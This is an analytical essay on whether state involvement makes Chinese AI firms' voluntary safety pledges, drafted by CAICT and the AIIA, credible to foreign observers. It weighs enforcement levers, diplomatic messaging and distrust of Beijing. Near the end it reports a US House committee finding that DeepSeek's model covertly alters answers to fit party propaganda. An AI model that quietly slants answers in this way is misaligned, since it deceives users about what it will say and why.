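# Does state organization make Chinese AI companies' safety pledges more credible abroad?

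## The pledges and the bodies that organize them

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), a voluntary six-point pledge on how they would test, protect and document their AI systems. According to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), CAICT drafted the pledge and released it through the companies' own association, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). CAICT is a state institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ("the industry ministry" from here on), and it also runs the alliance's secretariat.

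A foreign company or government considering one of these firms' models usually cannot see how the firm tests them. It does know that the firm has made a pledge and that a state institute organized it. The state's role could mean that Beijing would punish a company that ignored the pledge, or that the pledge is mainly meant for foreign diplomats. Readers who distrust the Chinese state may trust the pledge less because of its involvement. The signatories do want foreigners to believe them. In the English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), they call self-discipline "key to earning the trust of the global community".

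Governments elsewhere organize such pledges too. Britain and South Korea secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul Commitments, from 16 companies in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. In September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and other American firms signed a voluntary agreement at the White House, as did President Trump. The agreement lists no penalties, CCTV News (央视新闻) reported in *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026). The Chinese case differs mostly in how close the organizing body is to the ministry above it and to the companies that sign.

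### The alliance, the institute and the ministry

The AIIA was set up in October 2017 to help carry out that year's national AI development plan. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write that CAICT and other institutions founded it under the leadership of four state bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning; the Ministry of Science and Technology; the industry ministry; and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI services.

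Safety is a small part of the AIIA's work. It also runs conferences, training programmes and competitions, and helps direct public funding. When the start-up iDeepWise won the AIIA's medical AI competition in 2018, it received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan in investment from a state-backed fund. Luong and Arnold think sums like these could be decisive for a very young company. They would matter little to Tencent or Huawei, so subsidies are unlikely to make the big signatories keep their pledges.

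Of the 567 members on the AIIA's list in March 2020, 511 were companies. The state was more heavily represented in its leadership than in its general membership. State-owned firms and government members made up nearly half of the 28 vice-chairs, 19 percent of the board members one tier down, and 9 percent of the ordinary members. Luong and Arnold infer that the alliance's work reflects the central government's priorities, possibly ahead of the industry's own where the two differ. Their count is more than six years old, and the alliance has more than doubled in size since, so the proportions may have changed.

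By its plenary meeting of 3 February 2026, the AIIA had 1,439 member organizations and 45 working groups, up from ten groups in the 2021 study. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, listed the attendees. Gan Xiaobin, deputy head of the industry ministry's science and technology department, gave a keynote speech, as did Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of the same ministry who now chairs the alliance's strategic committee. Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, set out the tasks for the year. Gan's and Yu's speeches were mostly about growth and technology. Both asked for stronger industry self-discipline but put it last, after items such as chips, industrial applications and work abroad, though the order of a list proves little.

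Ministry officials attend and state their priorities, and the ministry's institute, CAICT, does the daily work. The companies also have input. In its January 2026 report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for guidance and support. All four had signed the pledge the report describes. A China Mobile official is also vice-chair of the strategic committee.

The pledge is still not an act of the ministry. Its text mentions no ministry, and the signatories present it as self-regulation. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Scott Singer, 2025), an early analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, describes the alliance as "guided by" the industry ministry and the government's backing as "implicit". Both descriptions seem about right. Foreign readers cannot learn from the pledge what the ministry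 would do if a company broke a promise.

### What the companies promised

In plain words, each signatory undertakes six things:

1. To name a leader responsible for AI safety and security, set up a team that assesses risks, and manage those risks from development through deployment. The company defines its own "realistic" risk baselines and takes "appropriate" measures when it works on open-source releases.
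2. To test models before it releases or updates them, including by red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find its faults. For large models the tests should cover general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.
3. To protect data. The company watches for data poisoning (someone planting corrupt examples in the training material), encrypts operational data, and keeps business secrets and users' files from leaking out through a model's answers.
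4. To secure the hardware and software that its AI runs on, with regular simulated break-ins and an emergency plan that settles who is accountable.
5. To disclose its safety measures, and to tell the public what a model can do, where its limits lie and what risks it carries.
6. To study the risks of newer applications, such as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) and robots, including their "uncontrollable elements", and to share the findings.

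Much of this is ordinary data protection and network security, which a large technology company would do anyway. The pledge has no deadlines, numerical thresholds, appointed inspector or penalties. The Seoul Commitments, by comparison, centre on risk thresholds and what a company will do if it reaches them.

The six points also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. The fifth is the easiest, because anyone can see whether a company has made a disclosure, as they can with the published research in the sixth. The first four are harder because they mostly concern what happens inside the company. A firm could satisfy much of the first by appointing someone, and words like "realistic" and "appropriate" let it judge its own work. The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" but don't say how stakeholders would exercise it.

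The first seventeen signatories cover most of the Chinese industry. Six are large technology groups: Alibaba, its affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud arm Volcano Engine. DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI are start-ups that build large models. SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm are older AI specialists, and 360 is a security company. The last two, China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom, are state-owned telecoms firms. (Anyone who looks up the English copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, should know that it has machine-translated company names: DeepSeek appears there as "DeepQuest" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything".)

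By Singer's count, the Chinese pledge was the first of its kind for sixteen of these seventeen companies, since only Zhipu had signed the Seoul Commitments. Moonshot, which Singer names beside DeepSeek as a maker of strong reasoning models, was not on the first list. China Mobile, a state-owned company that was a vice-chair of the AIIA in the 2020 membership data, signed a pledge that a state institute wrote. Enforcing the pledge against China Mobile would therefore come close to the state enforcing it against itself.

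### From December 2024 to November 2026

In July 2025, eighteen companies published accounts of their safety practices under the six headings. On 26 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT's president and representatives of other research institutions released a longer version of the commitments, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. It appeared in the name of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, with CAICT again in the lead. The Commitments Framework keeps the six points and adds language on the misuse of AI in high-risk settings and a seventh point on international cooperation.

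By January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signatories to the December 2024 text. This figure does not cover the seven-point Framework, which institutions launched.

In 2026 the pledges turned to AI agents, and organizers other than the AIIA joined in. In July the Internet Society of China released a pact on how agents collect and use personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies were the first to sign, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The pact is more about privacy than model safety.

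The larger step was the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development (智能体发展自律公约), which 20 founding bodies released on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The China Federation of Internet Societies organized the work, and CAICT drafted the convention with Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance's Douyin and others. Kuai Keji (快科技) relayed CAICT's announcement in *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026). The announcement names 18 of the 20 founders, including the phone makers Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi but not DeepSeek, Zhipu or MiniMax. CAICT counts itself as a founder, so it is also a party to the pledge it helped draft.

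Most of the convention's eight measures are about getting agents from different companies to recognize and work with one another, and about spreading their use. One covers security. Cui Shuang, a reporter for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, writes in *热点回应丨智能体进入“联网时代”？* (2026) that the founders are to build up risk assessment, monitoring and automatic cut-offs for abnormal behaviour, share information about risks, and guard against agents that exceed their authority, leak private data or slip out of control. The wording is weak, much as in 2024, with "strive to ensure" a typical phrase.

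CAICT's announcement says the convention carries out a policy document on AI agents that calls for stronger industry self-discipline. This ties the pledge to an official instruction more openly than the text of the AI Safety Commitments does. The CAC had no visible part in the December 2024 pledge, but Wang Jingtao, one of its deputy heads, spoke at the forum where the founders released the convention, as Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reported in *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026). The founders also said they would accept oversight by industry bodies and the public. Industry bodies are at least a more definite overseer than "all stakeholders", but the announcement mentions no power to punish anyone.

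### What it means for a pledge to be credible

A promise is credible to the extent that an outside observer has reason to think it will be kept. A company may therefore fully intend to keep its word and still not be credible to someone who has no way of knowing that. To judge a state-organized pledge, the observer needs evidence about whether the state wants the promise kept and whether the company will keep it.

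A little arithmetic shows how the two fit together. Let *w* be the chance that the state wants the promise kept, *a* the chance that the company keeps it if the state does want this, and *b* the chance that the company keeps it if the state does not care. The credibility of the promise is then

*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 90 percent chance of keeping its promise if Beijing is serious about it (*a*) and a 30 percent chance if Beijing is not (*b*). An observer who raises their estimate of the chance that Beijing is serious (*w*) from 20 to 80 percent should raise the credibility of the promise from 42 to 78 percent. If *a* is 60 percent and *b* is 50 percent, the same change in *w* raises it only from 52 to 58 percent. State organization can make a pledge much more credible only if it is good evidence of what the state wants and if the state's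 wishes substantially affect what companies do.

A state can have several reasons for organizing a pledge, so the fact that it organized one does not settle the first question. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for example, judged that government backing for CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". A state with that motive needs the pledge to exist and to look respectable, but it may or may not check what the signatories do.

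Even when a government is sincere, companies may not keep the pledges it asks for. In 2023 the White House collected voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* later scored 16 of those companies on what they had publicly disclosed and found an average of 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On the promise to secure model weights (the files that contain a trained model), the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights but says nothing about it would also score zero, so the scores understate good conduct to some unknown degree. They are still a reason not to treat a government's request as proof of what companies then do.

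Companies can also keep a promise for reasons unrelated to the pledge, such as customer demands or an existing legal requirement. CAICT's report reminds Chinese firms to complete a security assessment and an official filing before they launch a generative AI service, which overlaps with the testing they promised in the second commitment. Where the law and the pledge overlap, *b* is high from the start. A foreign observer may then have good reason to expect the testing, and the state's part in the pledge adds very little to that expectation.

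## The case that Beijing stands behind the pledges

Singer argued in January 2025, a month after the first companies signed, that the industry ministry's backing gives the pledges "particular weight" within Chinese regulation, because industry initiatives in China usually stay close to what the government wants. Singer also sees the AIIA as an early indicator of regulation, since its previous work, including a 2019 joint pledge, contributed to later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. On this view, the pledges may be an early version of rules that the companies will have to follow.

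China produced its own text even though the Seoul Commitments already existed and their organizers had approached Chinese companies. Singer's suggested explanation is that Beijing often launches a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international one, because ideas with Chinese roots have more lasting legitimacy in Chinese policy. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. If the AI Safety Commitments follow the same pattern, their overlap with the Seoul text suggests that Beijing was adopting the ideas as its own.

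Singer's claim is about how much weight the pledges carry inside China. That weight helps a foreign customer only if the pressure on companies extends to what the customer cares about, such as testing a model before release.

### How a pledge could become a rule

When companies sign a pledge that CAICT has drafted, they go on record as accepting practices such as red-teaming a model before release. CAICT also tests models and helps write technical standards on the same subjects, which can define words like "appropriate" in measurable terms. If a ministry later wants a binding rule, it can use this wording and these tests, and the largest companies would find it hard to call the requirement unworkable after promising to meet it.

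Parts of this sequence are already visible. CAICT has begun to develop an industry standard on the subject of the first commitment, according to its January 2026 report. The standard covers how a company organizes its AI risk management, what procedures it follows and how it controls risks throughout a system's life. In July 2025 the industry ministry's AI standards committee published a guide to the safety standards it plans to develop. A month later the ministry and other departments released draft measures on AI ethics for public comment.

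These documents are evidence that the same institutions are working on the same subjects, which is weaker than evidence that the pledge is becoming law. CAICT does not present any of them as a product of the pledge.

### What the alliance passes up and down

According to Luong and Arnold, a government sponsor typically sets up a Chinese industry alliance, gives it money and other policy support, and supervises its decisions. Guangdong province has called such alliances "an important lever and vehicle for the government".

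The AIIA is formally "driven by the market and dominated by companies", but Luong and Arnold give examples of it promoting state aims to its members. It argued that authoritative third-party platforms, such as the AIIA itself, should lead the standardization of AI chips rather than private companies, a position that matched the central government's preference for centralized standards. It also worked with one of its vice-chairs, the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, on a competition that promoted algorithms drawing on "military-civil integration".

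Companies can also pass their views to the government through working groups, which collect input from public and private partners and publish white papers. Government bureaus, leading universities and large technology companies contributed to a December 2020 white paper on intellectual property. CAICT's experts help develop policy and legislation, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. A company that thinks a proposed requirement is impractical can therefore object well before it becomes law.

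This is partly reassuring for a foreign observer, since companies are more likely to keep promises they had a chance to shape. It may also help explain why the pledge is so mild. Luong and Arnold called the effect of such alliances on China's AI development uncertain and noted that even state-owned companies do not follow every order from above.

### What the ministry and CAICT can do to a signatory

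The pledge has no penalties, so any pressure has to come from powers that the ministry and CAICT hold for other reasons.

Control over market access is the strongest of the state's means of pressure on companies. In November 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology barred Tencent from releasing or updating apps without approval and told app stores to enforce the order immediately, Caixin's *Tencent Barred From Releasing New Apps Over Data Breaches* (2021) reported. The ministry said that nine Tencent apps had broken its requirements and that it had publicly notified the company four times that year, according to CGTN's *Chinese regulator orders Tencent to submit new apps, updates for inspection* (2021). Three weeks later it had reviewed nine apps, including QQ Music and the business messaging app WeCom, and let their updates resume. Tencent then had more than 70 active apps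 and 100 games, according to South China Morning Post's *China tech crackdown*, so the order threatened a large business. Tencent signed the AI Safety Commitments three years after the order.

Since 2023 the ministry has also required app operators to file with it. *Mobile Apps Seeking to Operate in China Must Conduct Filings* (2023), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, called this a "pseudo-approval process". An AI company needs this filing to offer its chatbot as an app in China. But the separate filing for generative AI services goes through the CAC, so the ministry behind the pledge does not control the licence that bears most directly on AI.

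**Standards.** The ministry set up its AI standards committee in December 2024, the same month as the pledge. Its 41 members included managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). Under the ministry's founding plan, CAICT hosts the secretariat, the committee's remit includes risk prevention, safety governance and ethics, and the committee is to guide companies towards meeting its standards. By the end of 2025 the committee had more than 800 member organizations. Its working groups had approved 88 standards, and 52 were waiting for the ministry's approval, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*.

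Chinese law makes industry standards recommendations, so a company can ignore one until a regulator or a customer asks for it.

**Testing and certification.** CAICT has evaluated AI systems since 2018. By March 2024 it had tested more than 60 models from over 30 organizations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. Those four companies signed the pledge nine months later. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites several experts who said that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, because a good score helps them sell. CAICT, however, listed support for regulation in 2024 as one of the four main aims of its testing platform, Fangsheng.

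The same institution can also house both testing and standard-setting. In 2025 CAICT's AI institute ran a first round of tests on AI for robots, based on a standard that the ministry's committee was about to publish. Six companies completed the round.

A certificate matters more when a public buyer rewards it. In 2026 one Shanghai district government invited bids for a platform to run large models across its offices. It scored bids out of 100, with two points for each of two CAICT certificates held by the bidder's model-management software. Price counted for ten points, so the four points for certificates could decide a close contest. Both certificates were for capability, one for model development and the other for product features. Buyers could award points for safety certificates in the same way, but this district did not ask bidders for one from CAICT.

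**Funding.** The ministry also runs a competition for AI projects. Under MIIT's *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), companies apply through a CAICT website. Provincial authorities and central state-owned groups recommend projects, and the ministry chooses a shortlist. Shortlisted companies have up to two years to finish the work before an outside body tests it. The ministry asks provinces to support them with money, chances to try out their products and help getting them adopted. It tells recommenders to favour innovative projects with good commercial prospects and influence on their industry, and the notice does not mention safety pledges.

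Luong and Arnold found that Hangzhou required companies to take part in a local technology alliance to qualify for certain research subsidies, and that Wuhan reserved some AI investment subsidies for projects with alliance participation. Officials could make subsidies conditional on a safety pledge in the same way, though both schemes were local and neither concerned safety.

Subsidies and tender points probably matter most to the smaller signatories, while a ban on app updates would hurt even Tencent.

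### Disclosure first, verification later

When CAICT released CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), it announced that it would work with the signatory companies to put the Framework into practice through disclosure and "test verification" (测试验证). This is the best direct evidence that the organizers want companies to do more than sign. Disclosure lets outsiders see what a company says it does, and verification would have someone else check those claims.

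Companies had already begun the disclosure part. In July 2025, eighteen companies published accounts of 43 practices, such as how they organize their safety teams, set risk baselines, run red-team tests and respond to emergencies.

Verification was still a proposal in CAICT's January 2026 report. The report suggests that the industry could build on the pledges, trial environments and outside partners to test what companies do, partly to make sure that their disclosures are true. Its example is a Singaporean pilot that tested AI systems from companies in several countries under a common framework and was followed by a public report. CAICT also acknowledges that evaluators in China and abroad have not agreed on what to test or how. This disagreement is an obstacle to judging whether a model is safe, but a much smaller one to checking whether a company has the red team it describes.

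If CAICT published the results, it might have to report failures by companies that belong to its alliance and advise it on its reports. A plan to verify carries little of that risk, so it should count for much less than a published result.

### Would Beijing use its power?

The main objection is that a state may be able to enforce a promise but not intend to. In the formula from the previous section, the levers raise *a*, the chance that a company keeps its promise if Beijing wants it kept, but we can infer little from them about *w*, the chance that Beijing wants it kept. None of the cases above involved the AI Safety Commitments. The ministry acted against Tencent over existing requirements for apps, and only after four public notices.

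Beijing also has reasons to hold back. Singer suggests that the Chinese pledge may lack the red lines of the Seoul text because the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. A government with that worry would also hesitate to punish an AI company for breaking a voluntary promise. The ministry's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, gave the standards committee similar priorities in December 2025. According to SESEC, Xie asked for standards that would drive technical progress and speed up new products, and wanted the work itself to be "fast, superior, and strong". By October 2025 Singer and two co-authors were treating compliance as the key indicator, in Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

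People who hold the favourable reading can reply that a company does not need to be sure of punishment. Suppose that keeping a promise costs *c*, that a breach comes to light with probability *d*, that the state punishes a known breach with probability *e*, and that the punishment costs the company *L*. A company that cares only about money will keep the promise when

*c* < *d* × *e* × *L*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the promised safety work costs 20 million yuan and a Tencent-style suspension costs 1 billion. If every breach came to light, a 2 percent chance of punishment would be enough to make the company comply, but if only one in ten did, the chance of punishment for a discovered breach would have to be 20 percent. Companies that remember 2021 might well believe in a 2 percent chance, but 20 percent seems high for a pledge that carries no penalties.

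This reply works well for the promises that outsiders can check, but much less well for the internal ones that make up most of the pledge. CAICT's verification plan therefore matters a great deal to this reading, because regular checks would raise *d*, giving companies more reason to comply even if Beijing were no more willing to punish them.

Defenders can also argue that two years without visible enforcement is to be expected if the pledge is a trial run. The state lets companies try out a practice, CAICT turns it into a standard, and only then does a ministry decide what to make compulsory. The standards work fits this account. But the account also fits a government that never intended to go further, unless defenders say what should happen and by when. Their case would be much stronger if CAICT published test results naming a signatory as falling short, or if the ministry turned one of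 the six commitments into a requirement with penalties and cited the pledge as its source.

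## The case that the pledges are diplomatic messaging

If Beijing wants the pledges mainly for use abroad, two years without visible enforcement are easy to explain. The organizers need only a published text, an English translation and a place on a conference programme to tell foreign governments that Chinese companies take safety seriously. This view assumes that the organizers get most of what they want on the day of publication, not that the companies are lying.

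### What changes between Chinese and English

CAICT published the seven-point Commitments Framework of July 2025 in Chinese and English in a single article. In the Chinese text, the members of CnAISDA write that self-discipline is key to winning "the trust of society" (社会信任, *shehui xinren*). In the English text, they write that it helps them gain "the trust of the international community". The usual Chinese for "international community" is 国际社会, literally "international society", so the English in effect adds the word "international", which changes whose trust the pledge is supposed to earn. The English also adds "global" to the seventh commitment, referring to a "global intelligence divide" where the Chinese refers to closing the gap in access to AI.

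The association's name also differs between languages, with "development" before "safety" in Chinese and after it in English. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), who point this out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, suggest that the aim may be to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home.

They also reprint a proposal for international cooperation that CnAISDA shared in Paris in February 2025, and here the two versions differ in substance. The English version calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning (进行预警) about such systems, without thresholds. A foreign safety expert would look for thresholds because they are the core of the Seoul Commitments.

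The Framework's promises on safety teams, red-teaming, data, infrastructure and disclosure are nearly the same in both languages. Someone who wanted to mislead foreigners would probably have made the English promises stronger. CAICT also printed the two versions together for its Chinese readers, so it was not hiding the difference in wording. The wording is good evidence that the organizers had foreigners in mind when they prepared the English text, but weaker evidence that foreigners were the main audience.

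The China AI Industry Alliance's English text of the December 2024 pledge already included the phrase "the trust of the global community." That phrase alone is not enough to establish that this first pledge also addressed two audiences differently. Whether it did depends on the wording of the Chinese original.

Both pledges also open with the language of Chinese diplomacy. In October 2023 the foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which describes AI's profound influence on "economic and social development and the progress of human civilization" and warns of risks that are hard to predict. The Framework's Chinese text repeats the first phrase, adding only "global", and the English text of December 2024 has a close equivalent. But Chinese institutions routinely reuse official phrases, so we can infer little about motive from a shared one.

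### From San Francisco to Shanghai

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China was not among the network's ten initial members. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from Stanford University's DigiChina project. In DigiChina's view, not having an institute had at least partly kept China out of important technical discussions.

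The AIIA published the AI Safety Commitments the next month. About two months later, on 11 February 2025, CnAISDA held its launch event at the Paris AI Action Summit, where CAICT's vice-president, Wei Liang, presented the pledge as part of Chinese industry's work on safety. The audience included people from the Carnegie Endowment, the Brookings Institution and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. More than 140,000 people watched online, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

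CnAISDA released the Framework at an even more prominent event, a session of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that featured Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists warning about AI risks. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and proposed a global AI cooperation organization, to be provisionally based in Shanghai. Ministers and other representatives from more than 30 countries and international organizations also met there. A year later, President Xi Jinping himself spoke at the conference's opening ceremony (Dong, 2026, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*).

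The changes to the text fit the diplomatic reading. Under the new seventh commitment, signatories take part in international dialogues, share their experience of managing risks, and support public education and training. None of this affects how a company builds or tests a model. *Special Edition* (2025), a review of the conference by the Beijing-based AI safety organization Concordia AI, found the first five commitments unchanged. The sixth no longer mentions AI agents or robots and does not define the "frontier" risks it is meant to prevent.

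The Framework came from CnAISDA's members, which are universities and research institutes. A promise to red-team models before release carries less weight when it comes mostly from organizations that don't sell models. The membership is also one reason people dispute whether DeepSeek's absence from this "second round" means anything.

CAICT evidently regarded foreign approval as an achievement worth reporting at home. Its Chinese announcement said that unnamed foreign colleagues at the conference had "highly praised" China's efforts to get leading companies to make voluntary commitments. It also said that the Framework's new content showed Chinese industry's willingness to work with the rest of the world.

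The timing of the first pledge is weaker evidence, because December 2024 was also a busy month for AI policy inside China. The industry ministry set up its AI standards committee, and CAICT published three reports on AI development, governance and risk. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leadership had called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The pledge's timing fits this domestic agenda about as well as it fits the run-up to the Paris summit.

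Releasing a document at an international conference doesn't prove that its purpose is diplomatic either. The 2026 convention on AI agents was also released at one, though most of its measures are about making Chinese companies' agents work together. The Framework is stronger evidence of diplomatic messaging because its content also shifted toward diplomacy.

### An association for dealing with foreigners

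CnAISDA is the best institutional evidence that the pledges are diplomatic messaging. At its launch in Paris, Xue Lan, head of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, said the association brought Chinese expertise together to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xue said its job was to represent the Chinese side in dialogue with foreign AI safety institutes.

Singer and colleagues likewise concluded that its main function was to represent China abroad. They saw few signs that it would test models or do other domestic work, as the British and American institutes did. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including CAICT, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its listed address and phone number are Tsinghua's. When they wrote in June 2025, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with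 £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

CnAISDA's website was only in English when DigiChina looked at it in February 2025, and it still had no Chinese version when Elmgren and colleagues wrote about the association that October. The association's main public spokesperson was Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, who had introduced it in an English-language newspaper article. Elmgren and colleagues called it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

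This design lets Beijing offer foreign safety institutes a recognizable partner without choosing one of its competing institutions as the national champion or imposing new requirements on its developers. According to Concordia AI, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission used the Shanghai conference to become the first official to publicly confirm the government's support.

CnAISDA may have gained staff or a Chinese website since October 2025, but its role still looked much the same in January 2026. CAICT's report on AI safety governance that month discussed CnAISDA under international cooperation and cited an event it had hosted in Shanghai.

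CnAISDA has no staff, so it cannot check whether ByteDance has a working red team. But CAICT can test models, and it was running the pledge before CnAISDA's public debut. CnAISDA's design therefore helps explain why the Framework exists, but does much less to explain why CAICT wrote the original commitments.

### The pledge also has uses at home

Singer described the first pledge as "branded as a domestic Chinese initiative", which seems an odd choice if the goal was foreign recognition. Companies could seek that recognition more directly by signing the Seoul Commitments, which were still open. The UK government's official page for them, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records the addition of new organizations on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named 01.AI, Nvidia and the American start-up Magic among them.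 MiniMax signed around the same time.

Few other Chinese companies followed. CAICT counted 20 signatories to the Seoul Commitments in September 2025, which matches the original 16 plus these four, so Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek were not among them. Most of the companies that signed the domestic pledge had not signed the Seoul Commitments, the version best known abroad.

A defender of the diplomatic reading could argue that the companies stayed away from the Seoul commitments because of the deadline. Signatories had to set out their risk thresholds by the Paris summit, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI's review of the previous year. A company that signed only at home could get some of the credit for a similar promise without the deadline. This is plausible, but the companies may also have stayed away because Beijing preferred a Chinese text.

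CAICT's work after Paris is better evidence of a domestic purpose. It began collecting examples of companies' safety practices in March 2025, a month after the summit. By July, five more companies had signed the pledge: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Recruiting two Chinese security companies would do little for China's standing at a summit. CAICT's January 2026 report, written in Chinese for Chinese industry, lists the pledge alongside safety benchmarks under industry practice, while CnAISDA appears under international cooperation.

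The evidence is mixed, since the collected practices appeared around the Shanghai conference, where foreigners could see them. CAICT seems to use the same pledge for both purposes.

### Can a promise made for foreigners still bind?

When a government promotes a pledge abroad, foreigners can later quote it back. If a signatory released a dangerous model without testing it, Chinese representatives would have to explain the failure to the same people who had heard Wei present the pledge in Paris. A government that cares about its reputation has some reason to prevent such a failure. Without that risk of embarrassment, it could promote the pledge just as easily without meaning it.

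This reason is much stronger for promises whose breach foreigners would notice, so *w*, the chance in the earlier formula that Beijing wants a promise kept, can differ from one commitment to another. The invented company keeps its promises 90 percent of the time if Beijing is serious and 30 percent if it is not. If a wish to look good abroad makes *w* 70 percent for public disclosure but only 20 percent for internal testing, the credibility of the two promises is 72 and 42 percent. A foreign customer should then expect the company to publish a safety statement but be much less confident about the testing behind it.

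The people who represent China may also care more about safety than the government that backs them. Singer and colleagues describe the concern of the experts behind CnAISDA as authentic. One of these experts, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao, told the 2024 World AI Conference that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI's dangers. A diplomatic role gives such people more status at home, which they can use to argue for stricter policy.

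Some signs suggest that their concerns have reached China's top leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, held a study session on AI. Its official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues saw this as a hint that regulation might follow, but they were unsure whether CnAISDA could turn its prestige into policy. A foreign customer cannot yet infer much about what Tencent or Baidu will do from the sincerity of CnAISDA's members.

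### Do domestic versions lead to international agreements?

Singer describes a pattern in which a domestic version in "Party-speak" (the Communist Party's official language) comes before China joins an international effort. If the pledge follows this pattern, it could be diplomatic messaging and still prepare companies for real obligations.

In January 2025, Singer saw the Paris summit as the next opportunity for Chinese companies to sign the Seoul Commitments. 01.AI and MiniMax signed, but the largest companies did not. By June, Singer and colleagues were writing that it "remains to be seen" whether CAICT and the AIIA could use the Chinese pledge to align with international standards.

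Singer's main precedent, the Bletchley Declaration, was also easy to agree to because it was a statement by governments about shared risks and research, whereas Seoul-style risk thresholds could delay a company's product. China's proposal for a new AI organization in Shanghai also suggests that it may sometimes prefer to build its own forums. The precedent gives foreigners a reason to expect Chinese and international texts to become more alike, but little reason to expect Chinese companies to accept limits on their models.

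## The case that state ties make the pledges less trustworthy

Both readings so far rest on the assumption that a foreign customer would gain if Beijing took the pledges seriously. A third is based on the fear that Beijing can order a Chinese company to act against that customer. In the mild version of this reading, state involvement adds nothing to a pledge's credibility, while in the stronger version it is a reason to trust the companies that signed less.

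Congress has stated this fear most clearly. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes DeepSeek as "a profound threat to our nation's security". The committee found that DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company, and that the model covertly adjusts its answers to fit party propaganda, "as required by Chinese law". According to Taipei Times (2025), the committee found that up to 85 percent of answers were altered or suppressed, presumably on subjects like Taiwan and human rights rather than in response to requests for help with code. The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat jointly announced the report in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025),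 so the distrust isn't confined to one party.

The committee published its findings four months after DeepSeek signed the AI Safety Commitments. The executive summary doesn't mention the commitments, but two of the findings concern DeepSeek's promises to protect users' privacy and to tell the public about its model's limits. If the committee is right, DeepSeek was hiding a limit on what its model would say. According to the committee, the law required this censorship, and a voluntary pledge doesn't exempt a company from the law.

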